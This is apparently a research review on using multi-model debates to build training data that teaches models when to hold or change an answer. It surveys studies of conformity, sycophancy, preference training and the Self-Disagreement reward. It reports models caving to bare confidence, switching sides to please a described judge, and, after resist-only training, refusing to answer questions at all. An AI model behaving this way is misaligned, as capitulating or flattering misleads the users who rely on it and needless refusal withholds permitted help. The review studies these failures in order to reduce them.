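Refusing to let discussion change the answer does more harm than good. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) covers 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one model. Always keeping the majority answer from before the debate would have prevented 251 cases in which a right majority became wrong, but also 804 in which a wrong majority became right. Making simulated parties very stubborn would likewise remove many examples of justified yielding.

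Some of those corrections might have happened without any discussion, as they did for Hao and colleagues' agents. But when Li and colleagues tested models that reason at length before answering, debate produced more correct answers than private revision did. Bertalanič and Fortuna found no such benefit in small models. Builders should probably generate exchanges with strong reasoning models, though these models also turned some right majorities into wrong ones.

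More varied first answers do not stop agents from conforming either. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.4 to 0.7. Agents agreed less at first, but on arithmetic they adopted the most common answer 3.4 points more often. On the other questions, the rate fell only from 85.5% to 80.9%.

### Arguing for and against what a model believes

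If a builder assigns the sides, one model may have to defend a view it doesn't hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied how this affects its arguments. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a model's most common answer over five attempts as its belief, and dropped a question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145 questions.

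The models then debated one another for three turns each, and each model argued both sides. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it usually found the arguments against the debater's own belief clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

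Carro and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may produce more elaborate text when they argue for something they don't believe. The judge's own opinions may explain the persuasiveness result. Haiku, the judge, picked the same side in an average of 84.5% of the debates on a given question, whichever debater argued for it. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' beliefs, a model that argued for its own belief would have had an advantage however well it argued. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models write weak arguments for views they reject.

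Models also changed sides to match the judge's views. Carro and colleagues let models pick a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read about a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. Models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when there was no description. Dataset builders can avoid this by telling the models nothing about who will read the exchange.

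The judge also significantly favoured whichever debater spoke second in each round, in five of the six pairings of models. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage. Otherwise, a preference dataset built from the verdicts would partly reward speaking second.

When models disagree, the builder can use their repeated private answers to find a model that already holds each side and have it argue that side. When they all agree, the builder has to assign a side. The assigned arguments can still serve as challenges, and GPT-5-chat's ratings suggest that they may be good ones. But as in tournament debates, a concession by a model arguing an assigned side is not a real change of mind, so the record should mark the side as assigned.

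### What mixing models fixes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion makes their mistakes more alike. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?* using groups of three copies of a small model. Each group is equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between the copies in whether they are right. This is 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, the groups were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies spent those rounds thinking alone.

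Even after three rounds of debate, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the models reasoned separately. A builder who labels an answer correct because all the simulated parties came to accept it would therefore be relying on little more than one opinion.

Mixing models helps only a little on questions with right answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a team of two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0% on general-knowledge questions, against 72.1% for three Qwens. On common-sense questions, the scores were 85.9% and 85.6%. Mixing can also lower scores, since a weaker model can bring new mistakes as well as new ideas. One Qwen debating one Llama scored 81.0% on the common-sense questions, compared with 83.6% for two Qwens and 85.5% for a single Qwen with no debate.

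The effect is much larger on questions of policy. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had seven simulated evaluators read a debate and rank three options without seeing one another's rankings. Sela told each to favour a particular value, such as security or simplicity, and measured how concentrated their first choices were on one option. When each evaluator ran on a different model instead of all seven on Mistral-7B, concentration fell from 71% to 46% on a question about child welfare and from 46% to 23% on one about housing. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model but 12 of 35 with seven, where rent control won 15.

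Some of this extra disagreement came from models that did not follow their instructions. Three evaluators had the same instruction to favour security, but the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often based its arguments on performance instead. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned value. Sela then found that, for pairs of values that ought to conflict, both evaluators reasoned from their own values and disagreed in only 34% of cases on each question. A dataset builder would mainly want these cases.

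Sela also tried letting evaluators read one another's objections. Faced with many persuasive criticisms, the models switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one relevant counter-argument was enough to destabilise their judgements. Models of this size, around eight billion parameters, either kept or abandoned their position entirely. They never considered an objection and rejected it, so they are poorly suited to writing examples of that skill.

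### Filtering one exchange

In an invented example, a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. Model A privately answers that the coat costs $80 again, and model B answers $75. A says the two changes cancel out. B replies that it has checked carefully and is confident the answer is $75. A thanks B for the clarification and changes its answer to $75.

The final answer is right, so a filter that only checks answers against a key would keep this exchange. A dataset builder should still reject it, because A gave in although B gave no reason. A model fine-tuned on A's reply would learn to give in to confidence, and could do so even when the confident party is wrong.

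1. Compare A's private answer with its final one. They differ, so the filter has a change to explain.
2. Ask fresh copies of A to reconsider alone. If many of them reach $75, B's message may have had nothing to do with the change.
3. List what B added after A gave its argument. Here B added only that it was confident, so the exchange fails.
4. Check that A's concession names the new point and says what was wrong with its earlier argument.
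5. Run the exchange again with B's reason deleted. If A still switches, it was following the bare answer.

In a version worth keeping, B points out that the two percentages apply to different amounts. Adding a quarter to $80 gives $100, and taking a quarter off $100 leaves $75. A replies that it had calculated both changes from the original price, and corrects its answer to $75. Without B's explanation, A keeps its answer of $80. The builder should also keep an example in which A starts with $75, B insists on $80, and A keeps its answer and explains why.

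A model can do steps 3 and 4 by reading the transcript. Yao and colleagues' scoring prompt would need little change, since it already covers whether an agent offers its own analysis or merely echoes others. Scores above 60 mean clear sycophancy, so 60 would be a natural cut-off for rejecting an exchange. But Yao and colleagues used the scores only to study debates, so the benefit of filtering training data this way is untested.

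A model may decide to concede before it writes its reasons, so even good reasons in a transcript may have little to do with why it conceded. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, without reasoning in writing first. When an agent later changed its answer in the debate, this immediate answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Among agents that changed their answer while thinking alone, the figure was 13% to 35%.

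The other agents' reasons still moved Qwen3.5-9B's choice, about twice as far as the stated answers did. The rerun in step 5 is useful because it tests the effect of B's reason directly, without relying on A's account of it.

### What a filter can check

When the question has a known answer, a program can tell corrections from capitulations and count both. It can also check the arithmetic in the coat example. But some explanations involve more than arithmetic, so someone still has to read a sample to look for right answers supported by bad arguments.

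When a question has no known answer, a filter can still check that the parties really disagreed at the start, that the concession responds to a new point, and that the party doesn't concede when that point is missing. It can also check whether an argument fits the view it is meant to express, but this can change which views pass the filter. When Sela gave more weight to evaluators whose reasoning fitted their assigned values, the concentration of first choices fell from 46% to 41% on child welfare but rose from 23% to 27% on housing. On housing, the models that reasoned most faithfully mostly favoured deregulation, so giving them more weight also gave deregulation more weight.

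No such filter can establish that the new point justified the change. In 487 cases, Hao and colleagues' agents switched answers only after seeing reasons. A filter without the answer key could have kept all of these as examples of persuasion, though only 146 of the switches led to the right answer. On a contested question, a builder would need people to judge the arguments themselves, which takes expert time.

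## Training models on transcripts of discussions and debates

Models that argue with one another tend to agree too soon. One remedy is to train them on conversations between people, who concede less readily. Chuang, Tu and colleagues tried this in *DEBATE* (2025, revised 2026) and tested the trained models on new people and new topics. They aimed to simulate how opinions change in a group, but the conversations they collected include several things that the older archives lack.

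### The DEBATE conversations

The dataset covers 2,788 people living in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" or "Angels are real". Chuang and colleagues took most of the statements from opinion surveys and chose ones that divide Americans.

1. Each person privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and wrote down why.
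2. Each person wrote a short public post, then chatted with one other member of the group for four minutes. They did this three times, with a different partner each time.
3. Each person privately rated the statement again and gave reasons.

Because everyone met everyone else once, the researchers know what each person had read before writing each message. They also have each person's private opinion from before and after, which ChangeMyView and Wikipedia do not provide. The records still lack a crux, a correct answer and any rating of the arguments.

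Conversations like these are cheap to collect. Chuang and colleagues paid $10 an hour for sessions of 25 to 30 minutes, or about $4.17 to $5 per person. They recruited 2,832 people, so pay totaled roughly $11,800 to $14,200, or about $17 to $20 per complete group, not counting the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time. Expert ratings of the arguments would cost far more.

### Training on what people wrote next

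Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to predict the next message each participant actually wrote. The input included a description of the participant (age, politics, religion, occupation and so on), their first opinion and the conversation so far. The researchers did not train the model to predict messages that were off topic or incoherent.

In the main test, four copies of the model each played one member of a real group. Each copy received that person's first private opinion and first public post. The copies then wrote all the later messages and gave final opinions, which the researchers compared with those of the real group members.

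The researchers split the data in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 565 groups and tested it on 132 new groups whose topics had all appeared in training. In the second, they trained it on 75 topics and tested it on 32 new ones, which 196 groups had discussed.

Chuang and colleagues measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation, or spread, of a group's four opinions during the discussion. Suppose four people start at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one moves one step toward the others, to 4. The standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.83, a change of −0.29. If one person in each group made a similar move, the average change would be about −0.3.

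The table shows the average change for private opinions. Each entry for a model gives the figure before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, familiar topics | −0.10 | −0.34 → −0.06 | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.48 → −0.22 |
| New topics | −0.08 | −0.47 → −0.12 | −0.67 → −0.30 | −0.62 → −0.20 |

Before fine-tuning, all the models showed over-convergence, with simulated people coming to agree more fully than real people do. On new topics, fine-tuning removed 91% of the excess agreement for Llama, 78% for Mistral and 63% for Qwen. Fine-tuned Llama also predicted individual opinions about as well on new topics as on familiar ones. Its errors on final private ratings averaged 1.04 points on new topics and 0.98 on familiar ones, down from about 1.8 on both before fine-tuning.

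However, the averages in the table are easy to match. A simulation in which nobody ever changed their mind would score 0, which is closer to the human figure of −0.08 on new topics than the scores of fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral were.

A model can also match the average change without predicting which groups will converge, so Chuang and colleagues compared each simulated group with the real group it copied. On new topics, the change in spread for Llama's groups differed from the real change by an average of 0.86 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after. The improvement was modest, and the remaining error is several times the average change among people.

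The results for public posts were mixed. Before fine-tuning, Llama's average on new topics was already almost the same as people's (−0.10 against −0.11), and fine-tuning moved it slightly further away, to −0.08. Mistral's group-by-group error rose from 0.79 to 0.81. Qwen improved on both measures.

Chuang and colleagues also used the new topics to choose which version of each model to test. They saved several versions during training and kept the one that best predicted a set of validation messages from those topics. Choosing among three to five versions gives a model only a small advantage, but a stricter test would have used a third set of topics for this choice.

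### Resembling people is not arguing well

The training rewards a model for writing what a particular person wrote, whether or not it was a good argument. One published example concerns whether news organisations do a good job of reporting on government. The real participant began and ended at 1, certain that they don't. One partner told the participant, "you are blind or a moron", and the participant replied with a sarcastic thank-you.

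Untrained Llama, playing the same person, talked at length about independent fact-checkers and more diverse newsrooms, then ended at 6. Ideas for improving the news are a bad reason to change sides, because they don't show that the news is good now. Fine-tuned Llama ended at 1, as the person had. But in the second conversation, the two simulated partners sent almost the same remark about Trump back and forth three times in a row, so no one could learn from the exchange.

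The problem is worse for false statements. One of the 107 statements is that the position of the planets at your birth can influence your personality. If a participant believed this, heard a good objection and still chose 6, the model gets the best score by also choosing 6, so the training would teach it to be stubborn.

Chuang and colleagues were studying public opinion, so these limitations are not flaws in their work. They checked that the conversations were coherent and responsive, but did not set out to measure the quality of the reasons. A model that resembles ordinary people could still help train an assistant by playing the user who raises objections. To produce examples for the assistant itself to copy, a builder would have to select from the conversations, for instance by keeping those on factual statements in which someone moved toward the truth and gave a relevant reason. Nobody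 has reported how many of the 697 groups had such a conversation.

### Learning to argue either side

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, wanted to train a model to write a strong case for whichever side the user chose. Chatbots of that time often gave a balanced answer or argued for one side by default. When a user asked Vicuna, a small open model, for a case against mandatory organ donation and mentioned religious objections, Vicuna instead argued that donation was good.

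The DEBATUNE method uses debates between two copies of ChatGPT. One copy argues for its side, the other raises objections to flaws in the argument, and the first answers them and improves its case. After two rounds, the first copy writes a final statement that draws on the whole debate. The training data includes this statement but leaves out the objections it was revised to meet. The statement serves as the reply to a request that names the topic, the side and one short argument.

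Li and colleagues collected 710 topics, trained a model on 630 of them and tested it on the other 80. For each test topic, the model wrote three statements on each side, or 480 in all. GPT-4 then estimated how much of each statement supported each side, without being told which side the user had asked for. A statement passed if GPT-4 estimated that all of it supported the requested side.

| Small models trained on | Passed, arguing for | Passed, arguing against | Average |
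|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations with users (Vicuna) | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| The 630 topics, with ChatGPT's answers but no debate | 95% | 81% | 88% |
| The 630 topics, after one round of debate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The 630 topics, after two rounds | 96% | 98% | 97% |

Comparison with the second row separates the effect of the debates from the effect of practice on controversial topics. Debate accounts for nine of the twelve points gained over Vicuna, and almost all of those nine came when the model had to argue against the statement. A third round did not help.

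Human readers' judgments broadly matched GPT-4's. The readers checked 100 statements from each model, including all those GPT-4 had marked as failures, and judged that 11 of DEBATUNE's and 53 of Vicuna's contained material for the wrong side. These figures are not overall failure rates, because failures were heavily overrepresented in the samples.

The pass rate measures whether a model follows instructions, not how good its statements are. Another small model, Alpaca, passed 91% of the time, mainly by repeating the argument it had been given. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 compare the quality of the statements, and it rated DEBATUNE's better than Alpaca's in 157 of 160 comparisons.

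The skill carried over to new topics, but the model was tested only on the same task. Nobody challenged the model after it wrote its statement, so the test didn't measure whether it would keep or change its position when challenged. If anything, the training teaches a model to defend the side it is given, whatever the evidence. This would suit a model that writes challenges for another model to answer, but it would be bad training for an assistant that someone relies on to be right.

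The models are also old. Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the debates and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the first generations of Llama. Today's models may not need this training to keep arguing one side of a debate.

### Preferring the majority's reasoning

Both of these projects used imitation. A debate can also supply pairs of replies for preference training, if there is a way to decide which reply is better. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) let the debaters decide by majority.

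Three copies of a small model answer a problem separately. Each then reads the other two solutions and answers again. The method treats the most common final answer as correct instead of using an answer key. It marks the replies that reached that answer as preferred and the others as rejected.

Samanta and colleagues tried several ways of training on these replies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them, with Llama-8B tested on new problems from the same collections. MATH contains high-school competition problems, and GSM8K primary-school word problems.

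| Test | Before training | Imitating the majority's replies | Preferring them to the minority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one copy alone | 22.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| GSM8K, one copy alone | 57.9 | 42.1 | 77.4 |
| MATH, majority after debate | 32.8 | 34.1 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K, majority after debate | 74.0 | 66.3 | 81.9 |

Imitation barely improved results on MATH and worsened them on GSM8K. Preference training with direct preference optimisation produced large gains on both. Samanta and colleagues think this is because the model can compare whole lines of reasoning that survived the discussion with ones that did not.

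The models seem to have learned mostly how to solve the problems, and to a lesser extent how to use the other copies' solutions. When the researchers removed those solutions from the training prompts, Llama-8B's accuracy after debate on MATH still rose from 32.8% to 57.2%, compared with 60.8% when they were included. Across eight combinations of model and test, including the solutions raised accuracy after debate in six and lowered it in two.

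### The gains on unseen benchmarks

Samanta and colleagues also tested two models on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The models had trained on three sets of mathematics problems. The new tests were SVAMP (reworded arithmetic problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday situations).

| Unseen test | Qwen-2B, before → after | Llama-3B, before → after |
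|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 48% → 76% | 71% → 78% |
| GPQA | 0.5% → 17% | 0.7% → 11% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4% → 63% | 53% → 64% |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because both models still scored below 25% after training, and guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions. They scored under 1% before training, probably because they rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could read.

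The likely reason is that the researchers cut off each reply at 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. In a separate check on new problems from the training collections, removing this limit raised Qwen-2B's score on MATH from 11.6% to 38.9% without any extra training. Training then added 6.3 points, compared with 15.2 under the limit, so part of the original gain had come from learning to finish within the limit.

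On GSM8K, though, training still added 22.4 points without the limit, compared with 26.8 with it. Samanta and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from better problem-solving rather than better formatting. That seems right for GSM8K but less so for MATH. We would need the same check for the science and common-sense questions. The closest evidence comes from 40 competition problems that the models had not trained on. With the limit doubled to 512 tokens, training raised Llama-3B's score on these problems from four correct answers to eight.

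### When the majority is wrong

The method depends on the majority being right more often than the minority. Samanta and colleagues checked this on 2,226 replies to 742 problems and found that 68.0% of majority-side replies were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority-side replies. Majority agreement is therefore a useful but noisy signal of correctness.

In one of their examples, three copies of the model had to work out when a couple must leave home for an 8 pm flight if they have to check in two hours early and the trip to the terminal takes an hour. The correct answer is 5 pm. The copies first answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. After reading one another's solutions, the first copy switched to 9 pm, an hour after the plane leaves. The third kept its answer of 5 pm and explained that the others were adding the travel time when they should have counted backward.

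The third copy found the error in the opposing argument, explained it and held its position, which is what a dataset of productive disagreement should teach. But the majority answer was 9 pm, so the method would mark this reply as rejected and the two wrong ones as preferred.

Samanta and colleagues report that training corrected such cases even though the data contained examples like this one. Errors in the labels seem to average out on mathematics problems. Llama-8B scored 61.8% on MATH after debate when the true answers were used as labels, barely more than the 60.8% it scored with majority labels. On GSM8K, it did slightly better with majority labels.

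There is little reason to expect agreement among copies of a model to indicate the right answer on contested questions. In arithmetic, agreement is some evidence of being right, because correct calculations lead to the same answer while mistakes can lead to many different ones. But if three copies of a model agree that euthanasia is justified, they may just have picked up the same opinion from the same training data. Batra and colleagues found that three debating copies are worth little more than one independent voter, which further weakens their agreement as evidence.

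The method also makes copies agree more. On GSM8K, the share of Qwen-2B's debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. This is welcome on math problems, where more of the copies now get the right answer, but on a moral question it would be the over-convergence that Chuang and colleagues were trying to remove. Samanta and colleagues warn that the method could amplify existing biases and that it needs a model that is already fairly competent.

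### Statements that a divided group will accept

Another possible signal on contested questions is whether the people who disagree approve of the result. DeepMind researchers used this signal in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model read a group's opinions and proposed statements the group might endorse, and the people rated how much they agreed with each statement and how good it was. The researchers used these ratings to train the model to write statements with the highest expected approval across the group, and a final step ranked the candidate statements.

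More than 70% of the time, people preferred the resulting statements to those of models that had only been prompted for the task. The full system also did better than a fine-tuned model without the ranking step.

A model could win approval with statements so vague that nobody would object. To test whether the statements reflected what people had written, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statements, so the model was using individual opinions, at least to some extent.

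The training data here consists of opinions and ratings, with no exchange of arguments. The model learns what a divided group will accept, which is useful for mediation but doesn't require anyone to be right or to learn anything. A preference rate is good evidence of transfer only if both the questions and the groups are new. A model trained on many opinions about taxing the rich may have already learned which compromise people like, so it would not need to work one out from what the new group wrote.

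### Why the number of topics matters

The 32 new topics in the DEBATE test come with 7,930 human messages, but these provide limited evidence because messages on the same topic are not independent. If a model has a lot of information about euthanasia, it will do well in every conversation on that topic, and more of those conversations will not show how well it does on astrology.

Suppose we want to know the average benefit of training over all the topics we might have chosen. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true benefit from one topic to another, and σ the standard deviation of the remaining variation between groups on the same topic. With *T* topics and *G* groups spread evenly over them, the standard error of the measured average is

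√(τ²/*T* + σ²/*G*).

Adding groups shrinks only the second term. However many groups there are, the standard error can't fall below τ/√*T*.

In this example, the benefit is the reduction in the group-by-group error for private opinions, with τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8. The value of σ is close to the one implied by Chuang and colleagues' confidence interval on familiar topics, but τ is a guess. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the standard error.

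| Test topics | Groups | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 196 (as in the study) | ±0.15 |
| 32 | 1,960 | ±0.11 |
| 32 | Unlimited | ±0.10 |
| 196 | 196 | ±0.12 |
| 320 | 1,960 | ±0.05 |

On new topics, Llama's group-by-group error fell by 0.14, from 0.86 to 0.72. Under these assumptions, that is slightly less than the margin of error, so the benefit could be zero. Chuang and colleagues correctly resampled whole topics to get confidence intervals for their improvements, but they did this for the test on new groups, where the error fell by 0.26, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.41.

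The small number of topics also limits another of their tests. To check that untrained Llama over-converges, they compared it with people on seven topics, using a test that ranks the differences between the two. They report a *p*-value of 0.02 for public posts. With seven topics, the lowest *p*-value this test can produce is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, which happens when all seven differences point the same way. More conversations on the same topics could not lower that minimum.

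If a trained model beats the original on every topic in the test, a simpler calculation shows how often training might still fail. If training fails on a share *f* of all topics, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* randomly chosen topics is (1 − *f*)^*T*. At the usual 95% level, we can rule out only values of *f* that make this chance less than 5%.

| Perfect record on | Failure rate that remains possible |
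|---|---|
| 80 topics, as many as DEBATUNE's test had | up to 4% |
| 32 topics, as many as DEBATE's test had | up to 9% |
| 3 unseen benchmarks, as in Samanta and colleagues' main comparison | up to 63% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the topics are a random sample and unrelated to one another. The DEBATE topics include both "The world is better off because of science and technology" and "Science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier, and more comfortable". If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test topic is hardly new. A builder should group related statements first, then hold out whole groups.

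A study can use more topics without spending more. If each of the 196 test groups had discussed a different topic, the margin of error in the example would have been ±0.12. Having 1,960 groups discuss the original 32 topics would have made it only slightly smaller and added about $30,000 to $35,000 in participants' pay.

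## Rewarding models for holding and yielding at the right time

If a question has a known answer, developers can train a model directly on when to change its answer, by favouring replies that keep a right answer or give up a wrong one. The first attempts mainly aimed to stop models from following a mistaken user, so they didn't cover giving up a wrong answer.

### Learning to ignore the user's opinion

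Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned 17 public datasets into statements that are clearly true or false. For example, one dataset labels the phrase "this movie is great" as positive, so a statement that the phrase is positive is true and a statement that it is not is false. They added an invented user who agrees or disagrees with each statement, and trained models to give the right answer whatever the user thought. Before training, they removed every statement that a model misjudged when it wasn't shown a user's opinion. A model that doesn't know the answer can't learn that the answer is independent of the user's opinion, and might learn to guess instead.

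Researchers trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM and tested them on two kinds of question that were not in the training data. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often after training. In the other test, a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the models tended to agree too. Afterwards, the three larger versions almost always disagreed, but the smallest agreed with every false sum.

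All the sums in that test were false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but found that the models could not reliably recognise those even when no user gave an opinion. The users also gave no reasons for their opinions, so the models never had to weigh an argument.

Later methods had the same aim. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to answer as it would have if the user had not stated a preference for a wrong option. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), Beigi, Shen and colleagues rewarded a model for a correct final answer and for each reasoning step that reduced its uncertainty. They trained it on examples of users doubting a correct answer and users stating something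 false. They warn that fine-tuning against sycophancy often makes models reject correct claims and defend wrong answers.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this cost in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After a model had answered a question, they either had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure, or showed the model a reference note that supported the right answer. They then used preference training to make four small open models resist the user's pressure. This worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 the model also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown the note in at least one of two formats. The largest loss was for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset. It gave up right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often.

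Training on both kinds of example together helped, but both behaviours improved in only nine of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other. *Room to Reconsider* reports that the measured trade-off depends on how much a model may write before it answers.

The test by Ma and colleagues is easier than a real dispute because the notes always support the right answer. A model could pass it by accepting every note and ignoring every user who doesn't have one.

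### Balancing resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already trained models on disputes in which either side could be right. They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies under prompts that told it, for instance, to resist or accept persuasion, so each discussion branched. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies it led to. For example, a right reply that led to two more right replies and a wrong one would score 3.

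The researchers paired alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one, a method they called persuasion-balanced training. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the data. For comparison, they also trained models on only examples of resisting or only examples of yielding. The table shows the percentage of right answers Llama-3.1-70B gave in new trivia discussions.

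| Training | Other speaker is wrong | Other speaker is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Models trained only to resist almost never accepted a correction. Some refused to answer questions at all, which probably explains why they also did badly when the other speaker was wrong.

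The balanced model's skill carried over to other datasets. On a misinformation test, it adopted false claims 22.7% of the time, down from 60.8%. That test measures only resistance, and resist-only training did even better, at 15.1%. A test of teamwork on common-sense questions is more informative, because each model had to both persuade and listen. When the untrained 70B model worked with a smaller one, the team's final accuracy was 78.5% or 73.2%, depending on which model spoke first. With the balanced 70B model, the order made little difference (77.7% or 78.5%).

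Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied how a trained model decided whether to switch. The decision depended almost entirely on the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, and a simple formula using only those probabilities predicted it 95.9% of the time. Relying on these probabilities can work for trivia, where a model often recognises the right name when it is suggested. But on a problem with many steps, a wrong answer may look as plausible as the right one until someone checks the working.

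### How Self-Disagreement works

Abbasloo and Cheng trained models on this harder kind of problem, using a method they call learning through Self-Disagreement. A training exchange has four steps.

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if the answer looks right. It doesn't see the answer key.
3. The model returns to its first role, reads the challenge and gives a verdict on whether the challenge's final answer is correct.
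4. It gives its own final answer.

Training rewards the first answer, the verdict and the final answer, but not the challenge, so the model can't learn to get more reward by writing weak objections.

The questions came from eight datasets covering mathematics, science, code and common sense. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only those that the original model solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts, which left 476 of 2,629. The model would rarely have a right answer to defend on harder questions, and it would have little to correct on easier ones.

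The reward for one exchange is

*R* = *βS* + 0.4*V* + *T* − 0.5*C* − 0.5*B*.

*T* is 1 if the first answer is right, *V* is 1 if the verdict is right, and *S* is 1 if the final answer is right. Each is 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if the model capitulated, and *B* is 1 if it was stubborn. The multiplier *β* is 2 if the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. If a program can't read the first answer or the verdict, the reward is −0.75 whatever else happened, so the model can't avoid a penalty by withholding a verdict.

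The table applies the formula to 18 − 12, assuming that the verdict always matches the final answer.

| Outcome | First answer | Challenge | Verdict on the challenge | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held rightly | 6 | 7 | Incorrect | 6 | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Capitulated | 6 | 7 | Correct | 7 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Yielded rightly | 5 | 6 | Correct | 6 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Stayed stubborn | 5 | 6 | Incorrect | 5 | −0.5 |

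The model runs eight exchanges on each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If each of the four outcomes happened twice, the average would be 0.95. Training would then make the model more likely to hold or yield when it should, and less likely to capitulate or be stubborn.

The formula favours neither firmness nor deference, because a right decision is worth 1.9 points more than a wrong one in both situations (2.4 − 0.5 and 1.4 + 0.5). Suppose exactly one side is right, and the model thinks the challenger is right with probability *p*. Yielding then has the higher expected reward if 1.9*p* is greater than 1.9(1 − *p*), or when *p* is over one half.

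Raising the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 changes this. A right decision to yield is then worth 3.4 points, and the model should yield whenever *p* is above 1.9/5.3, or about 36%. When Abbasloo and Cheng tried this penalty, the models did yield more and hold less.

### Results and controls

The main test has 327 questions, each with challenges from 17 sources. Fifteen of the sources are outside models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other two are the frozen original model and the tested model itself. After Self-Disagreement training, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 75.8% of the time, up from 63.5%. Gemma-2 9B rose from 52.1% to 67.4%.

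Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the models on nine public benchmarks that were not in the training data, with each model arguing against its own answers. The table shows average accuracy, as a percentage, before and after this step. SCoRe is an earlier method that rewards a model for improving its answer after being told that the answer might contain an error.

| Training | Qwen, first answer | Qwen, after challenge | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, after challenge |
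|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Accuracy only | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Revising its own answer | 54.2 | 50.8 | 36.9 | 28.5 |
| Judging, then revising, its own answer | 54.9 | 52.4 | 37.1 | 29.3 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

The accuracy-only models trained on the same questions but never faced a challenge. Gemma's first answers improved as much with this training as with Self-Disagreement, but its accuracy then fell 14 points when it argued with itself. Over a run of accuracy-only training, Qwen's first answers on the 327 questions rose from 67.6% to 71.4% correct, but the share of right answers it gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

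Using more compute at test time did not close the gap either. Taking the most common of 64 final answers raised the original Qwen's score only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

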